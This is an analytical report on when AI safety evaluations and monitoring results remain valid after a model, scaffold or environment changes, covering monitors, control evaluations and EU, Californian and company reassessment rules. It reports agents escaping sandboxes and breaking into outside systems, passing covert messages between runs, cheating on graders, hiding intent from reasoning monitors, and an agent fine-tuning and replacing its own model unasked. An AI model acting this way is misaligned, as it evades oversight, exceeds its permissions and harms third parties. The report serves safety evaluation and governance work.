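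A real incident in September tested the monitors on new behaviour. A model in a training run reached the internet from an environment that should have been isolated. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. This is better evidence than the July replay because OpenAI did not know about the incident in advance. But it is only one case, and OpenAI would have had much more trouble reporting one that the monitors missed.

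The same article reports that OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as Astra, along with all internal Codex traffic. It also monitors most workloads of models that it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking. This is probably better coverage than METR and Redwood estimated, but the two can't be compared directly because the groups of models differ slightly and "most" could still leave a large share of workloads unmonitored.

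### Astra's written reasoning

OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor through its written reasoning. A detection rate measured on an earlier model could therefore be too high for Astra, even if the monitor stayed the same.

For example, suppose a monitor catches 90% of harmful runs in which the agent writes down what it intends and 50% of those in which it doesn't. If 90% of the recorded incidents contain a written intention, the monitor will catch 86% of them in a replay. If a new model writes down its intention in only half of its harmful runs, the monitor will catch 70% of them. The share it misses would rise from 14% to 30%, but a replay of the old incidents would still give 86%.

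The long-running model's behaviour is among the easier kinds to detect, because the model's reasoning showed that it was trying to get past the scanner. Testing a monitor on recorded incidents from such models would overstate how well it would do on a model whose reasoning reveals less.

OpenAI's reviewer model examines tool use as well as written reasoning, and the probes examine the monitored model's internal activity. The probes depend on that model's weights, since the patterns they look for may change when the weights do. OpenAI is still evaluating whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment. The frontier training runs and Codex traffic that skip the probes get a fuller review, but that review relies partly on written reasoning, which has become less informative.

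Training the model to write more acceptable reasoning would be a poor remedy. In OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), researchers penalised a model for reasoning about misbehaviour. Most of the misbehaviour continued, and the model learned to hide its intent. A developer who trained a model this way between two versions could mistake a drop in the monitor's alarms for an improvement.

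### Safety cases for training and other work

According to Help Net Security, OpenAI intends each type of workload to have its own safety case for monitoring, and any workload without one will be shut down automatically. If OpenAI applies this to training, a run could continue only while the company had adequate evidence that it could monitor the run.

Such a case is hard to write for a training run because the weights keep changing. It has to cover models that don't exist when it is written, so it has to reuse some earlier evidence. OpenAI already tracks signs of misalignment across training steps and uses them to help decide whether to continue or modify a run. These signs are useful only as long as the monitor can still interpret the model that training has produced.

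In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz that smaller-scale training and evaluations were helping to test safeguards in the meantime. This order is cautious, but results from small runs support a larger one only if the larger run does not produce a model much better at avoiding the safeguards. After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October. A safety case could set the conditions for such a pause in advance.

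One measurable condition would compare times. Let t_d be the time the monitor takes to detect a problem, t_r the time people then need to stop the run, and t_h the shortest time in which the agent could cause serious harm. The run may continue only while

t_d + t_r < t_h

In September, t_d was at most 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the run three minutes later, though stopping a run can take longer than starting to review it. OpenAI's reviewer model checks frontier training runs at the end of each turn and whenever the agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. An agent can do a great deal in one long turn, and the company is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. That limit would cap the wait for a check whatever model is in use, but t_h may fall with each more capable model, so OpenAI would need to estimate it again each time.

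Organising the safety cases by category of workload also creates a risk that the case for a coding workload, for example, will still rely on a detection rate measured on the old model after a new model takes over the work. Each case would therefore need to name the models and scaffolds it covers.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside reviewers, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, who will examine some of the evidence in assessments that complement its safety cases. Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The arrangement does improve on one term of the July pilot by allowing Apollo to explain how OpenAI's redactions affect Apollo's conclusions.

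Apollo will send a team of six for four months to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert safeguards, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it in internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. The conclusion depends on the last claim, because if investigators can't recognise that reasoning in a model such as Astra, they have less reason to trust a clean record from tests or internal use, including a record based partly on an earlier model whose reasoning was easier to read.

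## Tests that ran in a different configuration from the one assumed

To reuse a test result, a developer has to know which configuration produced it. In 2026, Anthropic discovered that some tests it believed were offline had run with an open internet connection. OpenAI had isolated an environment as intended, but its agents found a way out. In an experiment by the testing firm Irregular, an agent replaced its own model without being asked. These failures damaged different parts of the evidence, and each would have shown up in a different record.

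### An open connection in an outside firm's tests

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion on 21 July, Anthropic searched its past tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. In six of them, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, Claude gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

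All three incidents involved test environments from Irregular. Claude's task was to break into a fictional organisation's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open. Neither company noticed until the review. The two affected organisations that Anthropic managed to reach hadn't noticed either.

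The problem extended beyond Anthropic. TechRadar's *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction* reports that Irregular disclosed cases in which models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta left test environments and entered other organisations' networks. According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI says its Irregular incident was separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain rather than the individual models. The press accounts don't establish that the same setting was wrong in every case. But when several developers use one supplier, one mistake by the supplier can undermine all their results, so agreement between those results is weaker confirmation than it appears.

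Anthropic's first search, which relied on AI agents to read the transcripts, missed a set of runs that also had internet access, according to a later alignment assessment by the company. Anthropic found these runs in August while gathering material for METR. They included a fourth incident, from January, with an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, some 3,400 times as many as in the first search. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. A reliable record of each run's network access would have let Anthropic select the affected runs directly.

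Calculating how often such incidents happen requires the same record. Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but that is the rate for runs with an open connection only if every run had one. If only 600 did, the rate would be 1%.

The affected runs can't support a claim that Claude stays inside a sealed environment, because the environment wasn't sealed. Their capability scores are also doubtful. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, and a model that failed to find the hidden text may have spent that time on the wrong target. Results from environments with verified isolation are unaffected.

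The affected runs are still good evidence about the configuration that actually ran, in which the model lacked its usual cyber safeguards, had internet access it had been told it lacked, and had no limits on where to search. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could restart the models from chosen points and change what they saw. In July, it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude kept calling the internet a simulation. But when Anthropic showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 the evidence from that model's run one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its actions. These tests led Anthropic to revise its conclusions, and it now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness.

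Reruns also weakened a more hopeful finding from July. An internal research model had stopped its attack once it realised that its target was real, which Anthropic saw as a possible sign that newer models respond better. In most of the reruns, the same model kept attacking.

What Claude believed matters less for a control evaluation, because an open connection is a failed safeguard whether the model is mistaken, reckless or scheming. Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

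### A closed environment with a connected service

OpenAI's case was different because the sandbox itself had no direct internet connection, as the company intended. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that agents could still use an internal service that supplied software packages and had internet access to download them. The assumption that agents could get only packages through this service failed when they found previously unknown flaws in it and used it to reach the internet.

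The assumption that agents in separate runs could not communicate was also wrong. Many workloads used the same credential for the service, and agents began leaving one another messages there. A record that listed the sandbox's direct internet access as "off" would have been accurate but misleading, because an assessor also needed to know which services the sandbox could reach, what those services could reach, and which runs shared them.

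OpenAI had several chances to discover this. According to its technical report on the incident, an internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June, an alert led staff to related activity, but the on-call team advised that the run did not need to stop. After the service broke down in early July, OpenAI blocked the routes it knew about, removed the shared credential from new workloads and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. These repairs had produced a new configuration that was still not sealed, and the next day agents got back on the internet by another route. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems while looking for material that would help them pass the test.

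The messages between agents undermine any statistics that treat the runs as independent. If one agent can pass a discovery to the rest, 300 runs are no longer 300 separate attempts. A rough correction divides the number of runs, n, by

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

where ρ measures how closely the outcomes of any two runs are linked. With 300 failures and a modest ρ of 0.1, fewer than ten effective attempts remain, and the 95% upper limit on the success rate rises from about 1% to about 27%.

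The test scores are also unreliable. Most of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating, but they kept attacking Hugging Face because the published version of the test also checked whether a solution used the intended method. OpenAI's internal version did not check this, so it could have counted a stolen answer as a solution. A record of which grading code ran would show this difference.

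The damage to the model was the hardest to repair, because the model would keep whatever it had learned even if OpenAI rebuilt the service. The internal research model that drove the intrusion had trained while the message board and the unintended internet access existed, and unauthorised communication became more common over a training run that contributed to the model. Evidence that assumes a model was trained in isolation therefore cannot be used for this one, even when it runs in a properly sealed environment.

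Some results are easier to keep. The first message appeared on the message board on 12 May, so runs that ended before then could not have been affected by it. Of the 898 tasks in the test, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 before the incident, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Scores on the other 700 are less likely to be contaminated, but OpenAI would need to know in which runs the agents had read the messages to be sure.

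The agents in the incident ran without the safeguards, system prompts and automatic review that OpenAI's public products use. The intrusion therefore neither confirms nor refutes a control evaluation of those products, unless the evaluation relied on the same isolation.

### An agent that replaced its own model

In Irregular's experiment, the configuration changed while the agent was working. TechRadar reports that the firm used Alibaba's open-weight model Qwen to run a coding agent that maintained an AI application, which translated ordinary language into a made-up query language called kelp. Irregular told the agent that users were getting wrong answers to kelp queries, asked it to make sure the application could handle such queries, and gave it full access to the machine's command line.

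The agent fine-tuned the model and put the new version into service, though most people would expect it to fix the application's code. Nobody had told it to train or deploy anything. Because the application and the agent ran on the same model, the agent also replaced its own. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines self-improvement as an update to the model or scaffold that the agent itself brings about and commits. This change fits that definition because the agent, rather than a developer, made and deployed it.

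The new model could also reproduce three of the six invented pieces of data that Irregular had planted in the fine-tuning material: an access key, an email address and a home address. In another test, Irregular trained the original model to refuse questions about certain fictional companies, then complained to the agent that the application refused too much. The agent's fine-tune removed the restriction. TechRadar gives no success rate for either test, so the results show that an agent can cause such changes but not how often it would.

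Once the weights were replaced, every earlier result that depended on them became unusable, including results from tests of ability, refusal and alignment. A monitor that ran on the same deployed model would also have changed. Results about network limits and permissions could still be valid if the agent had not changed those settings. To tell which results still applied, an assessor would need to know exactly which weights were running at each moment, not just the model's name.

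Anthropic's February condition that a new fine-tune needs an audit would apply here only if someone knew a fine-tune had taken place. The condition's exemption for small patches is also a poor guide to this kind of change, because a limit on fine-tuning compute doesn't cover edits that involve no training. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model edited its own weights without any training, and its best edit raised its score on unseen maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. In earlier work at MIT, GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its maths score from 7.9% to 48.1%. These experiments did not test safety, and The Rio Times found no independent replication of the self-editing result.

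An agent can also change during a single test. *The Self-Modifying Agent Horizon* (tianpan.co, 2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, a coding agent that modifies itself while it works on a problem. The configuration recorded at the start of such a run may no longer describe the system at the end.

### What to record about each test

After its review, Anthropic wrote practices for outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. It asks them to verify the configuration before every evaluation, state what is in and out of scope in every prompt, and monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity as it works (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). The table extends these practices into a full record, with the level of detail in each entry based on the 2026 failures.

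| Entry | What to record | Failure that a vaguer entry would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model build | A checksum of the weights (a short code computed from a file, which changes if the file does) and the history of fine-tunes | Irregular's agent put a new model into service |
| Scaffold version | Code, tools, full prompts, memory, grading code, and limits on time and computing power | OpenAI's grading code differed from the published version |
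| Permissions | Every credential, which runs share it, and whether the agent can alter weights or safeguards | Separate OpenAI agents could communicate through a shared service |
| Network access | The result of a connection test from inside the sandbox, and everything that connected services can reach | Irregular's environments were open, and OpenAI's package service had internet access |
| Safeguards switched on | The version and settings of each monitor and classifier, and a list of those switched off | Test agents ran without the safeguards that customers' versions have |
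| Starting state | Files, messages and credentials left over from earlier runs | OpenAI agents on another model reused material that earlier agents had left behind |
| Changes | The time, the author (a person or an agent), the reason and who approved it | Irregular's agent changed the model without a person's decision |

Test logs need separate entries for the intended and measured network access. Anthropic's prompts clearly stated that there was no internet access, but this was wrong, and copying the statement into a log would have preserved the error. Anthropic now advises evaluators to write such limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment. An instruction still applies if someone has misconfigured the connection.

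The monitor also needs access to the measured setting. When Anthropic tested its newer offline monitors on the recorded incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Independent confirmation that the connection was open would have given the monitors evidence against that conclusion.

The record should include all prompts in full and in order. UK AISI had found that one sentence about scope greatly reduced attacks by Astra. In Anthropic's reruns, Mythos 5 stopped immediately 90% of the time when a reminder of the scope was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. The same sentence could therefore have very different effects in two scaffolds that place it at different points.

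The more often an evaluator checks the configuration, the fewer test results a mistake can put in doubt. Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January and the company found the problem in July, so about six months of tests in those environments came into question. If an evaluator runs 1,000 tests a week and verifies the connection every Monday, a mistake will usually affect no more than 1,000 runs. Verifying it before each run limits the doubt to the run in progress.

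Such mistakes are common enough to justify frequent checks. In April, Anthropic stopped all changes to its production training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as exploitable scoring, broken tasks and wrong settings. Each environment that Anthropic fixed needed a new certificate before returning to training. People still made errors, sometimes dismissing correct warnings.

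Identifying the model can be just as hard. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the model family behind the intrusion had stopped. Six days later, the company found and shut down another saved version from the same family. During the incident, an agent had also stored its own software in the package service under the name of a trusted benchmark. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it, but a checksum would have revealed the substitution and a log of names alone would not.

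The agent must not be able to edit the record. Irregular's agent had full command-line access, and OpenAI's agents gained administrator rights over the package service, so both could probably have altered a log stored on the systems they controlled. The logging system should run elsewhere and accept new entries but not changes to old ones. It should also record who approved each change to the model or scaffold. The researchers who ran the self-editing experiment want a person to approve every model that another model creates, so the entry for such a model would name that person.

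A test can cause harm even when its configuration is recorded accurately. In a separate test, UK AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions online. UK AISI knew the network setting, so it could attribute the result to the right configuration.

A record also can't list flaws that nobody has found. OpenAI warns that gaps often arise from combinations of seemingly unrelated changes, and recommends having AI agents continually try to break the properties that security depends on. Anthropic asks its partners to have the model under test try to escape before the evaluation begins, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model may hold back, as in any red-team test. The record can help direct these attempts. OpenAI could not have recorded the unknown flaws in its package service, but an entry showing that the service had internet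 access would have given a red team an obvious place to start.

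## When laws and company policies require a changed model to be assessed again

A complete record of a configuration shows what changed, but someone must decide whether the change calls for a new assessment. For the most advanced models sold in the European Union, the most detailed rules are in the Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Companies sign the Code voluntarily and can use it to demonstrate compliance with the EU's AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to a small number of providers, and its drafters assumed about 5 to 15 in their statement in *AI Act Documents*.

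A provider that has signed the Code must carry out a full assessment of a model's systemic risks before putting it on the market. Systemic risks are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models, such as loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The provider identifies and analyses each risk, decides whether it is acceptable, and adds safeguards if it isn't. It then sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. The provider can skip some of this work if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one.

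### The "similarly safe or safer" rule

The provider first needs a safe reference model. This model must have completed a full assessment with acceptable results, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. Models already on the market when the chapter came out in July 2025 are exempt from both requirements. The provider must also know the reference model well and have no other reason to think its risks are unacceptable. Under the Code, providers are presumed to know their own models well enough.

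The provider then compares the two models separately for each systemic risk, so a new model can be similarly safe for cyberattacks but not for manipulation. The new model must meet three conditions:

1. The provider foresees no materially different way in which the risk could lead to harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference on any relevant lightweight benchmark, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor gain in capability that doesn't materially increase the risk.
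3. The provider knows of no difference in architecture, capabilities, propensities (behavioural tendencies), affordances or safeguards that could foreseeably cause a material increase in the risk, and has no other reason to expect one.

Without the margin of error in the second condition, the rule would disqualify almost every new model. If two equally capable models take ten independent benchmarks, and the newer model has an even chance of scoring higher on each, it will score higher on at least one benchmark 99.9% of the time.

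But a real gain can also fall within the margin of error. If both models answer about 70% of 200 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error on the difference between their scores is about 9 points, so a real gain of 5 points could be mistaken for noise. Reducing the margin to 2 points would take about 4,000 questions. Samwald and colleagues tell providers to allow a wide enough safety margin for this uncertainty, which should mean counting the uncertainty against the new model.

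Small gains can also add up across releases. The Code does not clearly prevent a similarly safe model that has completed its own assessment from becoming the reference for the next model. If five successive releases each gained 2 points, the fifth could therefore be 10 points above the original reference, even though no single comparison showed an increase of more than 2 points.

The Code accounts for scaffolds better than a simple comparison of scores would. Providers must run the benchmarks under its general standards for evaluations, which call for scaffolding and tools equivalent to those the provider expects in use. Testing both models this way compares the new model in its new scaffold with the old model in its old one, which the provider needs to do to argue that the new model is no more capable. However, a lightweight benchmark may give the model no reason to use a new tool, and the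 scores would then be equal however dangerous the tool was.

The third condition covers such a tool only if the provider knows about the difference and can foresee its effect. For instance, UK AISI's stock reply caused trouble only with Astra, but a provider comparing Astra with its predecessors would have found no difference in that reply.

A reference model can also lose its status, for example after an incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The provider then has six months to find another reference model or complete the work it skipped. During that time, the Code doesn't require the provider to withdraw the newer model just because the reference model lost its status, though other duties may apply if the newer model's own risks now look unacceptable.

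### What a provider can skip

A similarly safe model still needs a risk assessment, appropriate safeguards and a Model Report, which must justify the comparison. The provider must also report serious incidents. The main exemptions reduce what people outside the company can check:

| Normal duty | Treatment of a similarly safe or safer model |
|---|---|
| Have independent outside evaluators test the model as part of the full assessment | Not required for that risk |
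| Give independent evaluators free access after release, including to a version with the fewest safeguards | Not required for that risk |
| Update the Model Report every six months for the provider's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies for every identified risk |
| Publish a summary of the Model Report where this is needed to manage the risk | Not required |

If a provider wrongly decides that a model is similarly safe, the first two exemptions together mean that no outside evaluator has to test it before release, and none has a right under the Code to free access afterwards. The AI Office still receives the provider's justification and can challenge it, but may have no independent test results to check it against.

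Other models may also go without outside evaluation. A provider can skip it if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

### Changes that require a new Model Report

Under the Code, a provider must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that its reasons for accepting the risks no longer hold. Samwald and colleagues give five examples of such grounds, and most could apply to a new tool or scaffold even if the weights stay the same.

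| Ground for an update | Does a new tool or scaffold count? |
|---|---|
| A condition that the provider listed in advance has occurred | Yes, if the provider listed it |
| The model's capabilities, propensities or affordances change materially | Yes, if the change is material. Additional tools and more computing power at the time of use are among the Code's examples |
| The model's use or integration into AI systems changes materially | Yes, if the change is material. A new scaffold fits most naturally here |
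| A serious incident or near miss involves this model or a similar one | Only after something has gone wrong |
| New developments suggest that the assessment was materially inaccurate | Yes, if the scaffold shows that earlier tests underestimated the model |

The first ground resembles Anthropic's lists of conditions that would undermine its sabotage argument. The Code requires every provider to describe the foreseeable conditions in which its justification would fail. A provider whose argument relies on an agent having read-only access should therefore list a change to that access among these conditions.

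If a provider deliberately changes a model in a way that triggers an update, it must finish the new assessment and the report before putting the changed version on the market. The new assessment can reuse any parts of the earlier one that are "still appropriate". For other triggers, the provider must finish within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. This looser deadline would also apply when a company gives a tool only to its own internal agents, because that change never reaches the market.

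A provider's most capable models need an update every six months even if none of the five grounds above applies, unless the provider qualifies for an exemption. One exemption applies if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report. Unlike the five grounds, this exemption has no materiality threshold. Read literally, it would no longer apply if the model gained even a minor new tool, although the provider could still qualify for another exemption, such as by planning to release a more capable model within a month.

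OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its obligations in Europe and California, is narrower. Its examples of reasons to update a report are a material change in capabilities through further training, a use or integration that materially increases risk, and a serious incident. It does not mention affordances or additional tools. It also exempts a model from the six-monthly update if its capabilities have not materially changed, whereas the Code's exemption also depends on propensities and affordances. The listed reasons are only examples, and the Code's terms still apply to a company that has signed it. But an engineer who follows OpenAI's wording could conclude that a new tool needs no review if benchmark scores stay the same.

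### One new tool with write access

In an invented case, an AI agent helps engineers at a large cloud-computing company diagnose faults. The agent can read the settings of live servers. The model's developer then releases a version with the same weights and benchmark scores, but with a new tool that lets the agent change those settings.

The two versions can be compared under the Code even though their weights are identical, because it treats versions with access to different tools as different versions of a model. The read-only version is a valid reference, assuming it passed a full assessment. For loss of control, the comparison would go as follows:

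| Condition | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No materially different route to harm | No | The agent could now shut down servers or turn off their logging |
| No higher benchmark scores | Yes | The scores are equal |
| No known difference that could materially increase the risk | No | The provider knows about the new affordance and can foresee what it allows |

The new version doesn't qualify as similarly safe, even with equal scores, because the provider must meet all three conditions. The provider therefore can't use the exemption from outside evaluation. It must also update the Model Report and finish the underlying assessment before release, because the new tool materially changes the model's affordances and undermines a justification based on read-only access.

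If the tool could instead write only to a temporary folder that the system deletes after each task, it would probably be reasonable for the provider to conclude that the tool opens no new route to serious harm and that the earlier version remains a good reference. The weights and scores are the same in both cases, so the decision depends on what the tool can write to.

The provider could legitimately argue that server access is also safe because a person approves every change, but the conclusion would then depend on that approval. The Code requires providers to test safeguards in proportion to how much their decision depends on them, including under adversarial pressure, so the provider would need to test whether the agent could get a harmful change approved. The Code's examples of adversarial pressure are fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions),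 which usually come from people. A control evaluation would treat the agent itself as the adversary, as the loss-of-control risk requires.

### California and the company policies

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The largest developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments in the report. The act doesn't define "substantially modified", but the largest developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial.

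A new scaffold alone probably does not require a new assessment under SB 53. The act defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, including later fine-tuning, and a scaffold does not change the trained model. A developer could choose a broader definition in its framework. OpenAI's framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does not specify when a model counts as substantially modified. Its detailed rules on updating reports apply to models subject to the EU's AI Act.

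OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, covers any significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such as "significant new features", that makes the earlier reports on capabilities or safeguards "no longer reasonably applicable". It also covers agents used only inside the company if they substantially advance the frontier of capability. In unclear cases, an internal Safety Advisory Group decides whether the policy applies. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision on the group's recommendations about deployment and safeguards.

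A scaffold change can therefore be enough at OpenAI, but someone must first judge that the old reports no longer apply, which is often what a new test would establish. The same difficulty affects the rule for incremental updates, which the policy covers if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". A company can't discover an unexpected increase without testing for it. Models that OpenAI fine-tunes or distils from one below its High threshold ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe that their capabilities have increased significantly. (Distilling means training a smaller model to imitate a larger one.)

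The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls for a risk assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. Later versions of the model need another assessment if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better, which Google DeepMind decides internally. A scaffold that greatly improved performance might require a new assessment, but wider permissions that left performance unchanged probably would not.

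Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies more on a schedule, with a new risk report planned every three to six months. When Anthropic releases a model it considers significantly more capable than those in the last report, it must also discuss how the model changes the analysis. A new scaffold doesn't trigger an immediate report under these timing rules, and none of the conditions in Anthropic's February report explicitly covers new scaffolds.

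| Rule | What triggers reassessment | Who decides | Is a new scaffold alone enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Reasonable grounds to doubt the earlier justification, and a six-monthly update for the most capable models | The provider, with the AI Office receiving the report | Yes, if the change is material |
| SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer, under its published framework | Probably not |
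| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | A new model, or a significant change in deployment that makes earlier reports inapplicable | The Safety Advisory Group in unclear cases | Yes, if it is a significant new feature and the old reports no longer apply |
| Google DeepMind's framework | A new model, or a later version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | Google DeepMind | Only if it brings such a gain |
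| Anthropic's policy | Three to six months since the last report, or a significantly more capable model | Anthropic | Not immediately |

A fixed schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change or admitting that it matters, but it delays reassessment. If a company reports every six months and adds tools at random times, tools will be in use for an average of three months before the next report. Anthropic's policy used to have a more specific rule, which required a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation. The six-month trigger covered models that had become more useful to an attacker without a new training run.

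### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

In 2025, OpenAI expected to update the *Preparedness Framework* before any of its models reached Critical, the highest capability level. On 18 August 2026, the company announced further changes after finding that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes them as a rewrite already in progress. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI more cautiously promises to "evolve" the framework so that its safeguards cover both training and deployment and better reflect the environments where models operate.

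Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical under the Preparedness Framework. On 28 September, the company was still working on a framework to codify its training practices, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. OpenAI now believes developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out protections for research, internal deployment and external deployment. A move from one stage to the next is easy to recognise, but a company can also add a dangerous tool within a stage.

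A rewrite would be a good time to make the rule on changed deployment conditions more precise. OpenAI's definition of Critical cyber capability already refers to a "tool-augmented model", and the company says Astra meets the threshold "with the right tools and access". Whether a system meets the threshold therefore depends partly on its scaffold, and the trigger for reassessment could take scaffold changes into account.

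OpenAI has already adopted one rule of this kind. On 7 August, it began requiring monitoring whenever Astra runs with tools, in addition to its existing requirement for training and evaluations. Staff can apply this rule by checking whether the model has tools, without deciding whether a tool is a significant new feature. But the rule doesn't require anyone to test whether the monitor can recognise misuse of a new tool.

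### Saving time without losing the adversary

There are good practical reasons for the shortcuts. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for most model evaluations. A provider that released an update every month and tested them one after another would be testing for 240 business days a year, nearly all of them. It could run tests in parallel, but qualified testers are scarce. The Apollo Research assessment that Mowshowitz describes will take 24 person-months for one company, and much of the evidence will concern models that OpenAI may soon replace.

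OpenAI explains that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often and with less training, so it needs automated tests that can keep up. It uses slower expert investigations to check the automated results. It also expects most deployments to need few new safeguards or safeguard tests, because they can reuse existing ones. Reuse is sensible if the safeguards and the threats are the same. Repeating an expert review for a harmless change would take testers away from a model that needs one.

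Reassessment after a change to the environment can be just as disruptive. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. It reported "great cost and delays" to frontier research, and a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused on 18 August. If every minor update required a similar review, developers would have a strong incentive to combine updates into larger releases or to describe real changes as immaterial.

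The shortcuts rely heavily on capability, but a control evaluation measures whether safeguards hold against an adversary. Two models can have equal scores on every benchmark even though one is harder to monitor, for example because it writes down its intentions less often. The Code lists less legible reasoning as an example of information that belongs in a Model Report, and a known loss of legibility could disqualify a model from the shortcut. However, a provider that compares only benchmark scores may never detect that loss.

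Equal scores are more useful when a safety case depends on the model's inability to do something and the benchmark measures that ability well. For example, if the old model couldn't carry out any step of a serious cyberattack, and good tests show that the new one can't either, an outside evaluation may add little. Relying on equal scores is much harder to justify when a model is capable and its safety depends on monitoring, permissions or human approval, as is increasingly the case for models the Code covers.

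Providers could address much of this under the current Code. Their frameworks must already name trigger points for lighter tests between full assessments, and they may define these points by a model's affordances, such as its access to tools. A provider could require a short adversarial test whenever an agent gains write access to a live system or to its own safeguards, regardless of its benchmark scores. Before any customer could use the cloud-computing agent's new tool, testers would try to make the agent shut down servers or disable logging with it.

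## Proposals to re-test only the parts an update affects

An evaluator can limit a re-test to the parts an update affects only after someone has identified those parts. A short adversarial test of the cloud agent's new tool would show whether the agent can use it to shut down servers, but the tool might also change the information the monitor receives. Two methods help trace such effects, one from educational and psychological testing theory and one from software verification. In both, developers record what each earlier result depended on.

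### Finding the links that an update reopens

*When benchmark inferences do not compose*, the July 2026 paper that describes an evaluation as a chain of inferences, is about projectibility, meaning whether evidence about observed cases justifies a conclusion about unobserved ones. Its method is to describe both ends of each link with five fields (the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome measured and the period covered) and then compare neighbouring links. If one study ends with a bare model and the next begins with a model in a scaffold, connecting them takes separate evidence. Even if all five fields match, the evaluator still has to check that the links' assumptions are compatible and that the same evidence isn't counted twice.

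An update changes some of these entries and reopens the links that use them. The paper illustrates this with an invented law firm whose lawyers review memos drafted by an AI application. In one test, 1 of 200 reviewed memos had a serious defect, which puts the upper limit on the rate of serious defects at 2.35%, below the 3% that the firm tolerates. The test supports the claim for that exact configuration. The claim is "unresolved" for a later model or database index, because the firm hasn't tested one. The firm can either freeze the application or agree in advance which changes will trigger a new test.

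Suppose a company replaces the model in its coding agent but keeps the same scaffold, permissions, monitor and reviewers. The table shows how the method applies to the evidence from the old control evaluation.

| Earlier evidence | What the new model changes | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions of harm and rules for scoring attacks | Nothing | Keep |
| Tests showing that the sandbox blocks known routes to the internet | Nothing, for those routes | Keep, but have the new model look for other routes |
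| 300 failed attacks by the old model | The object: a different model made the attempts | Collect again |
| The monitor's detection rate | The population: the new model may attack differently | Collect again, using the new model's attacks |
| The monitor's false-alarm rate | The population: ordinary work may look different too | Collect again on a sample of ordinary work |
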